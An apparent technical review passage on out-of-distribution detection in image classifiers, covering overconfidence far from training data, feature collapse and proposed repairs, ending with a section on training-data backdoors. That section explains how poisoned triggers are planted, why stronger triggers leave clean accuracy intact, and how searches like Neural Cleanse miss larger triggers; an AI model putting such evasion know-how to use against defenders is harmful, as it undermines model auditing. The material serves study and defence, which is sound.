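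We should therefore expect confidence to rise when a measurement can grow without limit and the network has no layer that rescales it. Confidence should usually fall when the content changes but the range of values stays the same, as with most foreign images. The same applies to text, because a language model has a fixed vocabulary and its words can't grow in size. Inputs optimised to produce large features are an exception, even within a limited range. When Hein and colleagues changed each pixel of their blurred noise images by up to 0.3 to maximise confidence, the CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC fell from 0.827 to 0.035.

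A drift towards the constant doesn't always lower confidence either. In one of the hospital databases in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, 12.6% of patients died. A model that ignored its input would predict survival with 87% confidence, more than a good model would have for many difficult but ordinary patients.

Designers can use the drift towards a constant prediction by choosing a suitable loss. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, which was 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the constant prediction gives declining a higher reward than guessing. The network declined more often as the images became noisier, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did.

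### Repairs with and without guarantees

Some older classifiers are uncertain far from their data by construction. Hein and colleagues analyse radial basis function networks, in which each class score is a weighted sum of the terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$ over the training points $x_l$. Far from every training point, all the terms vanish and the classes become equally likely. With $K$ classes, every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

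$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

where $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. For ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Hein and colleagues considered a similar guarantee for ordinary neural networks an important open problem.

They also tried two changes to the training. CEDA adds noise images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. ACET, a stronger version, first alters each noise image to make the network as confident as possible, then trains on the result. The table shows the AUROC of confidence for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.

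| Tested against | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| Blurred noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |

Both methods helped with distant images but not with CIFAR-100, the shift closest to the training data. They also can't remove the theorem's effect. After ACET, the median factor by which noise had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but large enough factors still produced confident predictions.

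Rashid and colleagues obtain a guarantee by adding an extra class for "none of these". In a method called PreLoad, ordinary classes have logits that are linear in the last layer's features $h$, while the extra class has the logit

$$z_{\text{none}}=\sum_j w_j h_j^2+b,\qquad w_j>0$$

If the features grow without limit, the squares eventually outgrow every linear logit. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can then reach a confidence of 1 in the limit, whatever network computes the features. For ReLU networks whose features keep growing, they prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray.

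The guarantee doesn't specify how far from the data an input must be before the extra class has the highest logit, because that distance depends on the weights learned in training. In the earlier one-input network, suppose the extra class has the logit $h^2/10-5$. At $x=10$ its logit is 5, far below class A's 19, so the confidence in class A is still almost 1. The extra class has the highest logit only beyond about $x=22$. If its logit were $h^2-5$ instead, this would happen beyond about $x=3.2$.

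Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 random images from outside the training set. They compared PreLoad with methods that use such images in other ways. The table shows the FPR95 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of results are for artificial inputs, made by multiplying noise by 10,000 or by moving it 10,000 units in a random direction. The last column is the average over six sets of valid images, including other datasets and noise.

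| Method | Multiplied noise | Noise moved far away | Valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 99.7% | 51.1% |
| Equal probabilities on foreign images | 100% | 100% | 11.7% |
| Extra class with a linear logit | 20% | 40% | 5.7% |
| Gaussian mixture fitted to the features | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 0% | 6.0% |

Training on foreign images made the classifier much better at detecting valid ones but could leave it unable to detect inputs far from its data. PreLoad's squared features fix these distant failures, but on valid images it does no better than an extra class with a linear logit. PreLoad's success on valid images comes from the foreign training images, so it may be weaker on kinds of data they don't cover. The linear version also varied greatly between training runs, which a designer might not notice by testing only on valid images.

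A repair for existing classifiers leaves the network unchanged. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, prove that if confidence tends to 1 as an input grows, at least one feature in the last hidden layer must grow without limit. They therefore add a penalty for unusually large features to an existing anomaly score $s(x)$:

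$$s'(x)=s(x)+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert\max(h(x)-\tau,0)\bigr\rVert_2$$

For tables, $\tau$ was set to 1.1 times the 99.9th percentile of the feature values on held-out familiar data. In the one-input example, where $h$ reaches 2 on the training data, $\tau$ would be about 2.2. The input at 10 would exceed it by 7.8, and the penalty would keep growing with distance. The correction improved the AUROC of softmax confidence by 45.6%, averaged over five tables with artificially scaled inputs, and by 41.1% when the foreign data were real patients from another database.

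The penalty is zero for a foreign input whose features stay within the usual range, so only the original score can detect it. Because PreLoad uses only the network's features, it also can't distinguish a foreign image from a training image with the same features.

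## Why do unfamiliar inputs end up with familiar internal features?

A network can give an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a training image, even when the two look nothing alike. This usually happens because the network was trained to predict labels. That training favors features that separate the classes, and keeping other information does little to improve the predictions, even when that information would make the unfamiliar image obvious to a person.

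### Distance and density in feature space

Feature-space detectors mostly use the last hidden layer, which turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Unlike a nearest-neighbour detector, which needs the features of individual training images, the Mahalanobis detector stores only the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features around those averages. With $h(x)$ for the features of input $x$, its anomaly score is

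$$M(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature, this is the squared number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average. Density detectors instead fit a probability distribution to the training features, often one Gaussian per class, and flag inputs whose features have low density under that distribution.

### What training on labels discards

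One example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one feature, $h=x_1$. In its training data, $x_1$ is close to −1 for one class and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, and $x_2$ is always 0.

| Input $(x_1,x_2)$ | Distance from the nearest class centre | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0) | 0.2 | 4 |
| (1.5, 0) | 0.5 | 25 |
| (1, 10) | 10 | 0 |
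| (1, 1,000) | 1,000 | 0 |

Training inputs score 1 on average, so the detector can flag the input half a unit away but accepts the one a thousand units away. If foreign inputs have ordinary values of $x_1$, their scores follow the same distribution as the training scores, and AUROC is 0.5 no matter how far $x_2$ has moved. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) call this problem feature collapse, meaning that the network maps foreign inputs to the same regions of feature space as familiar inputs.

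Ordinary training can produce such a network. Suppose the feature starts as $h=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_2=0.5$. The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is always 0 in training, so the labels don't affect $w_2$. But training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If it removes 0.1% per step, $w_2$ falls to about 0.00002 after 10,000 steps. With $w_1=1$, an $x_2$ of 1,000 then moves the feature by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Without weight decay, the same input would move it by 5,000 standard deviations.

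Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give a more general linear version in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Each input is $x=ya+s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes and $s$ is noise unrelated to the label. They argue that a linear network with a penalty on its weights keeps only the direction $a$, because any other direction adds to the penalty without helping to predict the label. A shift at right angles to $a$ then leaves the features unchanged.

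The argument needs to assume more than that the noise is unrelated to the label. Suppose $x_1$ is the label plus the background brightness, and $x_2$ is the brightness alone. Then $x_2$ contains no information about the label, but subtracting it from $x_1$ recovers the label exactly, so keeping $x_2$ helps the model predict the label. The resulting feature, $x_1-x_2$, changes when $x_2$ alone changes, but not when the brightness changes, because that shifts both inputs equally.

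Logits can lose even more information than features do. A classifier with 2,048 features and six classes computes six logits, which respond to at most six directions in feature space. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, 2025) examines the energy score, which is based on the log of the summed exponentials of the logits. If the features of a foreign input differ from those of a familiar one only in directions that the last layer ignores, both inputs get the same energy. *FEVER-OOD* proposes using fewer features and adding a training term that strengthens the last layer's weakest response. These changes can't help when both inputs have the same features.

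### Neural collapse concerns the training examples

Neural collapse is a different phenomenon with a similar name. It happens to the features of training examples when training continues after the classifier has stopped making errors on them. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four parts:

- The features of all training examples in a class converge on one point.
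- The class points end up equally far from their common centre and equally far apart in angle. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, so three classes sit 120 degrees apart.
- The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class point.
- The classifier assigns each input to the nearest class point.

Neural collapse doesn't determine where a network maps foreign inputs. Suppose one network outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive and −1 otherwise, while another outputs 1 and −1 only in narrow ranges around the training data and 0 everywhere else. The training examples have collapsed completely in both networks, but the first maps every foreign input exactly onto a class point, while the second maps every foreign input to 0, away from both class points.

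When foreign features do lie away from the class points, neural collapse makes them easier to detect. If the standard deviation within a class shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the Mahalanobis score of a foreign feature half a unit from the class average rises from 25 to 2,500. Liu and Qin use this in a detector called NCI, which subtracts the overall average from an input's features and measures how well the result lines up with the weights of the predicted class. Liu and Qin also expect foreign features to be shorter, so NCI adds a small multiple of the features' length.

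### Foreign features often gather near one point

Their reason for this expectation is that training has to push the class points apart, which requires long feature vectors, and nothing pushes foreign features outwards. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already found that foreign features concentrate near a single point, and explained it by how features move during training. Write $F(x)$ for the features of $x$, $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mathcal L$ for the loss. As training proceeds,

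$$\frac{dF(x)}{dt}=-\sum_m \Theta(x,x_m)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial F(x_m)},\qquad \Theta(x,x_m)=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial F(x_m)}{\partial\theta}^{\!\top}$$

where the sum runs over the training examples $x_m$. All inputs share the same weights, so every update made for a training example also moves the features of other inputs. An input moves far if its features depend on the weights in much the same way as those of the training examples, which is what $\Theta$ measures. Before training, all features lie close together. The training examples then travel away, and very dissimilar inputs mostly stay behind.

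Huang and colleagues use this to detect unfamiliar inputs. They run images of random noise through the trained network, find the centre of the resulting features, and flag inputs whose features lie close to it. The strangest inputs should be the easiest to detect this way. The table gives AUROCs for their method and two alternatives.

| Familiar / foreign | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis | Distance from the noise centre |
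|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.899 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.773 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Dogs / other ImageNet images | 0.885 | 0.833 | 0.931 |
| Sharp faces / blurry faces | 0.717 | 0.739 | 0.783 |

They also corrupted ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity, and every method they compared detected stronger corruption more easily. The AUROCs in the table are optimistic for the Mahalanobis detector and for their own, because both combine several layers with weights fitted to 1,000 images from each pair of datasets, and a designer who doesn't know the foreign source wouldn't have those images.

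Concentration near one point has the opposite effect on detection from feature collapse, because the network loses the differences among foreign inputs but keeps the difference between foreign and familiar ones. This concentration isn't universal. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs of bounded size, which excludes the scaled-up inputs that make a classifier's confidence grow with distance. In Liu and Qin's tests with an ImageNet classifier, adding feature length raised the AUROC from 0.668 to 0.739 on a near shift and from 0.927 to 0.970 on iNaturalist's nature photographs. It made no difference with a CIFAR-10 classifier, because the foreign features were not noticeably shorter than the familiar ones.

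*RankFeat* reports another kind of concentration. The matrix of an image's high-level features tends to have a larger top singular value when the image is foreign, meaning that a single pattern accounts for more of the matrix. This pattern also largely determines the predicted class. The method removes it before computing an anomaly score, which takes away most of the basis for foreign images' predictions.

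### The domain feature collapse theorem

Feature collapse should be worst when all the training images come from one narrow domain, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Whether an image shows tissue at all is useless for telling one tissue type from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, state this as a theorem. They split each input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and assume that:

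- $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent in the training data, which all come from one domain.
- The class features determine the label $y$.
- The representation $z$ is a function of the input that keeps all the information about the label.
- Among such representations, training finds one that minimises $I(x;z)-\beta I(z;y)$.

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ is a constant. The objective rewards information about the label and penalizes every bit the representation retains about the input. According to the theorem, the best representation has $I(x_d;z)=0$, which means it contains no information about the domain features.

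The proof can be condensed into a few steps:

1. Since $z$ is a function of $x$, the information it keeps about $x$ equals its own entropy $H(z)$.
2. Every allowed $z$ has the same $I(z;y)$, namely $H(y)$, so the objective reduces to making $H(z)$ as small as possible.
3. The smallest possible value is $H(y)$, which $z$ reaches by encoding the label and nothing else.
4. The label is independent of $x_d$, so $z$ is too.

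With eight equally common classes, for example, storing the label takes three bits. A representation that also stores one bit about the image's shade takes four bits but doesn't predict the label any better.

Real training differs from these assumptions. Networks minimise classification error with no explicit penalty for retaining information, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur. Domain and class features may also be related, for instance if a stain colours some kinds of tissue more strongly than others.

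A larger gap in the argument is that the theorem's conclusion doesn't imply that detection will fail. Mutual information describes the training data, and independence there doesn't limit what the network does with other inputs. A representation could output the label for every slide of colon tissue and a special value for everything else. It would encode only the label on the training data, which satisfies the theorem, but it would also detect inputs from other domains perfectly. Predicting failure therefore requires the further assumption that networks don't learn such special values. The weight-decay example gives a reason to expect this, but only experiments can show how far it holds.

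### How much domain information survives

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 narrow datasets, including tissue slides, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They held out about a third of the classes in each dataset as a near shift, and used images from other domains, such as digits, street scenes and chest X-rays, as a far shift. The table shows FPR95 for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. The averages exclude a rock dataset, and the Colon columns cover the colon tissue slides. ReAct is a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits.

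| Detector | Average: held-out classes | Average: other domains | Colon: held-out classes | Colon: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% | 59.1% | 53.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% | 40.8% | 12.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% | 39.0% | 61.2% |

On average, images from other domains were easier to detect than new classes from the same domain. ReAct reversed this pattern on Colon, missing 39% of unfamiliar tissue images but 61% of images that weren't tissue. Softmax confidence showed a smaller reversal on satellite images, missing 41% of held-out classes and 50% of other domains. On Colon, softmax confidence accepted 96% of texture photographs and 38% of handwritten digits, but only 3% of chest X-rays, which are also medical images.

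The same table shows that the features had not lost the domain. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to relate errors to information. If half the inputs are foreign and the features carry $I$ bits about whether an input is foreign, any detector's error rate $e$ satisfies

$$-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)\ge 1-I$$

If the features carried only 0.1 bits of information about whether an image is familiar, every detector would err at least 32% of the time. But the Mahalanobis detector on Colon accepts 12.5% of foreign images and rejects 5% of familiar ones, an average error of 8.75%, so by the inequality the features carry at least 0.57 of the possible 1 bit. ReAct's failure on the same kind of network therefore comes largely from how it uses the features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that poor detection doesn't prove a lack of information.

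Better evidence that training on labels makes other domains harder to detect comes from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on a very broad collection of pictures. With its original features, a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 0.9% of images from other domains as familiar. Fine-tuning the model to classify the narrow datasets raised that rate to 25.4%, though it lowered the rate for held-out classes from 79.7% to 61.9%.

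The 2026 paper measures the features' effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which their variance is spread. For six of its eight datasets, the effective rank was within about 15% of the number of classes. A network trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 features but an effective rank of 5.2.

Yang and colleagues prove that familiar and foreign inputs will have close distance scores if both kinds of features almost vanish outside these few directions and look alike within them. But close scores don't guarantee poor detection. If every familiar input scores 0.001 and every foreign one 0.01, the difference is tiny but AUROC is 1. Their measurements also suggest that the condition rarely holds in full, since foreign features had more energy outside the main directions than familiar ones did in 38 of 40 training runs.

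A detector can use that remainder. The Mahalanobis score magnifies it because the training data hardly vary in those directions. This may explain why the score did so much better than softmax confidence on other domains. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, use the remainder more directly. They project an input's features onto the part of feature space that the training data occupy, and use the length of the part removed by the projection as the anomaly score. Wu, Yu and colleagues, in *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, aim to strengthen the same signal by keeping training features in a low-dimensional subspace and the features of unfamiliar inputs in the remaining dimensions.

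### Borrowing features from a broadly trained model

Since DINOv2 recognises other domains so well, Yang and colleagues put it in front of the classifier as a filter. The filter measures the distance in DINOv2's feature space from an image to its fiftieth nearest training image, and rejects the image if that distance exceeds a threshold set to accept 99% of the training data. An ordinary detector that uses the classifier's features then checks the images that pass. For ReAct on Colon, adding the filter cut the FPR95 on other domains from 61.2% to 0.7%, while the FPR95 on held-out classes rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.6%. For the nearest-neighbour detector, the filter cut the average FPR95 on other domains across the datasets from 25.8% to 2.5%.

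The filter depends on clean training data. The rock dataset contains odd images, such as a marble countertop. Accepting 99% of the dataset therefore required a threshold so loose that the nearest-neighbour detector with the filter still missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Accepting 98% reduced the miss rate to 27.9%, but a stricter filter also rejects more familiar images.

Running a second model on every input costs computing time. Teacher-guided training, the method of the 2026 paper, uses DINOv2 only while the classifier learns:

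1. Compute the teacher's features $u(x)$ for each training image and subtract their overall average $\mu$.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class averages. With $P$ for the projection onto those directions, this leaves $r(x)=(I-P)(u(x)-\mu)$, which describes style and other variation within classes.
3. Train the classifier on its labels as usual, but also train a small extra network to predict $r(x)$ from the classifier's features. The extra loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between prediction and target.
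4. Discard the teacher and the extra network.

The classifier must now keep information that it could drop if it only had to predict the labels. The table shows the average FPR95 over eight datasets for a ResNet-50. The paper defines FPR95 as the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of foreign ones, so lower is still better.

| Detector | Held-out classes: ordinary | Held-out classes: teacher-guided | Other domains: ordinary | Other domains: teacher-guided |
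|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 73.01% | 66.72% | 51.31% | 42.18% |
| Nearest neighbour | 70.28% | 68.39% | 34.98% | 22.71% |
| Mahalanobis | 70.12% | 59.07% | 25.55% | 13.94% |

The Mahalanobis detector improved by about 11 points on both kinds of shift. Applied directly to the teacher's features, it scored 1.09% on other domains and 81.21% on held-out classes. The classifier therefore learned only part of the teacher's ability to recognise foreign domains, but it did much better than the teacher on new classes. Average classification accuracy held up, although accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 points. When the classifier was itself a DINOv2 model, the Mahalanobis figure for other domains only fell from 22.30% to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher adds little to a student that started from the same weights.

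The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on Colon, which fits the proposed cause. But rank can't be the whole explanation. The rock classifier already had an effective rank about 62 times its number of classes, yet in the 2025 experiments the Mahalanobis detector missed 44% of images from other domains on the rock dataset, compared with 12.5% on Colon.

### Networks that preserve distance

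Another approach prevents feature collapse through the design of the network and needs no second model. It requires that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs:

$$K_L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\;\le\;\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\;\le\;K_U\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. A foreign input that lies at least $\tau$ from every training input has features at least $K_L\tau$ from theirs. The network with $h=x_1$ violates the lower bound, because two inputs that differ only in $x_2$ have the same feature. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

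Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both properties by combining residual connections with spectral normalization. A residual layer outputs $x+g(x)$, where $x$ is its input. Spectral normalization limits how much the weights can stretch any direction. If it keeps changes in $g$ below a fraction $c<1$ of the change in the input, the layer multiplies distances by a factor between $1-c$ and $1+c$. For ten layers with $c=0.5$, the overall factor is between about 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee can be very loose. It also can't cover a whole image classifier that has fewer features than pixel values, because any continuous function from many dimensions to fewer brings some distant inputs together.

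Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains such a classifier, fits one Gaussian to the features of each class, and flags inputs whose total density under these Gaussians is low. The table compares DDU's AUROC with that of the entropy of the softmax probabilities, another measure of a classifier's uncertainty, and with that of five networks averaged together.

| Trained on / tested against | Softmax entropy | Five networks | DDU |
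|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | – | – | 0.875 |

DDU matches the five networks on CIFAR-10 with a fraction of the computation, and detects the larger departure more easily. It does much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Its AUROC there was 0.594 with a ResNet-50 and 0.632 with a wider version. With VGG-16, which has no residual connections or spectral normalization, the density score's AUROC was 0.517, close to chance. This comparison supports the idea that the design matters, but VGG-16 differs in architecture as well as normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues note that residual connections may account for part of the benefit.

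Preserving pixel distance may not preserve the differences people care about either. Brightening a familiar photograph can change its pixel values more than replacing a small object in it with one absent from the training data.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that repairs of this kind can't solve the underlying problem. A feature detector measures how far an input's features are from the training features, and a confidence detector measures how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source, and training a classifier only to separate its own classes doesn't require it to learn features that would show this.

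In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped its features for cats, since nothing in training required it to separate the two, and the Mahalanobis detector identified dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence scores can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects are familiar but have more than one reasonable label, so the classifier is unsure about them. Confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

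The researchers also estimated the best that any feature-based detector could do. They trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign features, although a real detector would have no foreign features to train on, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. On a near shift from ImageNet, this error was still above 5% for a very large DINOv2 model. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one can't. Separately from this estimate, restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions most useful for a particular foreign dataset raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most with one foreign dataset made detection of others worse, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the foreign data will be.

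The paper finds that the obvious remedies have similar limits. One network was trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for foreign images. It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Averaging over many plausible networks helps when the networks disagree, but with more training data they agree more closely, even on foreign inputs.

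The best reply is that a designer who lacks the foreign density $q$ can't compute the likelihood ratio, so every detector has to use a substitute. The substitute should then be judged by how reliable it is, and under what conditions. Work on neural collapse and the movement of features gives reasons why familiar features should be long and well aligned with the class weights, while foreign ones often are not. These reasons explain why feature detectors work as often as they do, though they don't guarantee success.

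Pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, as the paper acknowledges, and this matters most for large departures. A model trained on a broad range of images is rewarded for learning what distinguishes tissue from textures and digits, even if the classifier built for tissue is not. Its error of about 1% on other domains is hard to reconcile with a claim that features can't reveal a foreign source. Its 81% error on held-out classes is what we would expect from the argument. For an image classifier, better features could probably fix most of the reversals caused by feature collapse, but new classes within the same domain remain hard to detect.

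## Are backdoors with far-off triggers harder to find?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually by adding altered examples to its training data. These examples contain a trigger, such as a small coloured square, and have whatever label the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears. An input with a trigger also departs from normal data, but in a way the attacker chose.

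A backdoor trigger farther from normal data leaves fewer signs in the model's accuracy on clean data, so testing that accuracy is less likely to reveal it. Defenders can also search the model for a pattern that acts as a trigger, but searches for small patterns can miss one that covers more of the image. If defenders inspect incoming inputs, however, those that contain a far-off trigger are usually easier to recognise.

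### Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) analyse a classifier with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. The inputs in each class follow a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, with mean $\mu$ for class 1, mean $-\mu$ for class −1 and the same covariance $C$ for both. The attacker takes a share $\varphi$ of the training set, all from class −1, adds a trigger $\alpha v$ to each of these inputs and changes their labels to 1. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ is its strength. A linear classifier trained on this data learns weights $\theta$ and predicts class 1 for an input $x$ when $\theta^\top x$ is positive.

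With $\alpha=0$, the poisoned examples are simply mislabelled, and each one cancels the influence of a correctly labelled one. With a strong trigger, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples using the trigger direction alone, so they compete less with the clean ones. The average of $\theta^\top\mu$ measures how well the weights line up with the difference between the clean classes. If training minimises squared error and the trigger direction is unrelated to that difference, this alignment is approximately

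$$h_\mu(\alpha)=\frac{a\,\bigl[1-2\varphi+\varphi(1-\varphi)\,b\,\alpha^2\bigr]}{1+a+\varphi\, b\,\bigl[1+(1-\varphi)a\bigr]\alpha^2}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the spread of the data and the penalty on large weights. The alignment always rises with $\alpha$. For losses such as the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the classifier approaches the one it would have become without the poisoned examples.

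Clean accuracy depends on the alignment relative to the variation in the classifier's output:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top C\,\theta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Doubling every weight doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so accuracy stays the same. With unlimited data, better alignment has almost no other effect than this kind of scaling. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors, and better alignment makes the errors matter less. For a linear classifier of CIFAR-10 aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, such errors account for about a fifth of the output's variance.

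The gain in accuracy may be very small. With 5% of the examples poisoned, the formula allows alignment to rise by at most 11%. If accuracy is 80%, and random errors make up a fifth of the variance and don't change with $\alpha$, an 8% rise in alignment adds only about a third of a percentage point to accuracy, so the clue that a stronger trigger removes was already faint.

Flynn and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier that their theory doesn't cover. They trained it to tell aeroplanes from cars with 5% of the training images poisoned, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The model's accuracy on clean images also increased with the strength of the trigger used in training.

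Other experiments confirm that ordinary testing reveals little about backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers under eight backdoor attacks. Accuracy on clean images was between 86.2% and 87.1%, while accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%.

### Stronger training triggers can weaken the attack

In the ResNet-18 experiment, the trigger's strength varied in training but was fixed at 0.5 at test time, because an attacker often can't make a trigger arbitrarily strong in the real world, where it might be a sticker on a stop sign. As the training strength increased, the share of successful attacks rose, peaked and then declined.

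The linear model explains the decline. The classifier's weight on the trigger direction is $\theta^\top v$, and $h_v$ is the average of this weight. An input from class −1 with a trigger of strength $t$ has an average score of $t\,h_v-h_\mu$, and the attack usually succeeds if this is positive. When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight on it is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so $h_v$ shrinks. A weaker trigger at test time then has little effect.

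*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that the trigger is the same in training and in use. It proves error bounds, for both clean and triggered inputs, that fall as the trigger gets longer. The bounds depend on how often a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction. If clean inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, this happens 32% of the time for a trigger of length 4 but only 0.3% of the time for one of length 12. When clean and triggered inputs overlap less, the model can learn the normal rule and the backdoor rule without confusing them.

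The two results are compatible, as the squared-error formulas show for $a=b=1$ and 5% poisoning. Without any poisoning, the alignment would be 0.500.

| Training trigger strength | Alignment with clean classes | Score, trigger of strength 5 in use | Score, same trigger in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.452 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 0.470 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.481 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
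| 20 | 0.485 | −0.13 | 0.93 |

Clean accuracy therefore becomes less informative in both settings, but the backdoor becomes less dangerous only if something limits the trigger when the model is used. In tests on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues raised the pixel value of a square patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 255, in both training and use. Accuracy on clean images rose from 0.90 to 0.93, and the share of triggered images given the attacker's label rose from 0.87 to 0.99.

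### Searches for small triggers miss large ones

A defender who has the model but not its training data can search for a pattern that changes the model's predictions. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of this kind, relies on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Changing a few pixels is enough to push any image into the attacker's class, while other classes need much larger changes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure:

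1. For each class, find the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images from all other classes to it.
2. Measure the size of each pattern by adding up its absolute values.
3. Compute how far the smallest pattern is from the median size, and divide by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the sizes usually vary.
4. Flag the model if the result is above 2.

Suppose nine classes need patterns of sizes 80, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120, while the tenth class has a backdoor and needs only 20. The median is 100 and the median absolute deviation is 10, so the index is 80/14.8, or 5.4, and Neural Cleanse flags the model. If the backdoor instead needs a pattern of size 90, the smallest pattern belongs to a clean class and the index is only 1.3, so Neural Cleanse doesn't flag the model even though the backdoor still works.

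In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how detection depends on trigger size. They planted square triggers of increasing size in classifiers of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, poisoning 5% of the training data each time. They then ran three search methods and measured how often the patterns each method found made the classifier assign images to a single label. They counted a backdoor as detected if this happened more than 50% of the time. A dash in the table means the backdoor was not detected.

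| Trigger size in pixels | MNIST: Neural Cleanse | MNIST: K-Arm | MNIST: CatchBackdoor | CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10: K-Arm | CIFAR-10: CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
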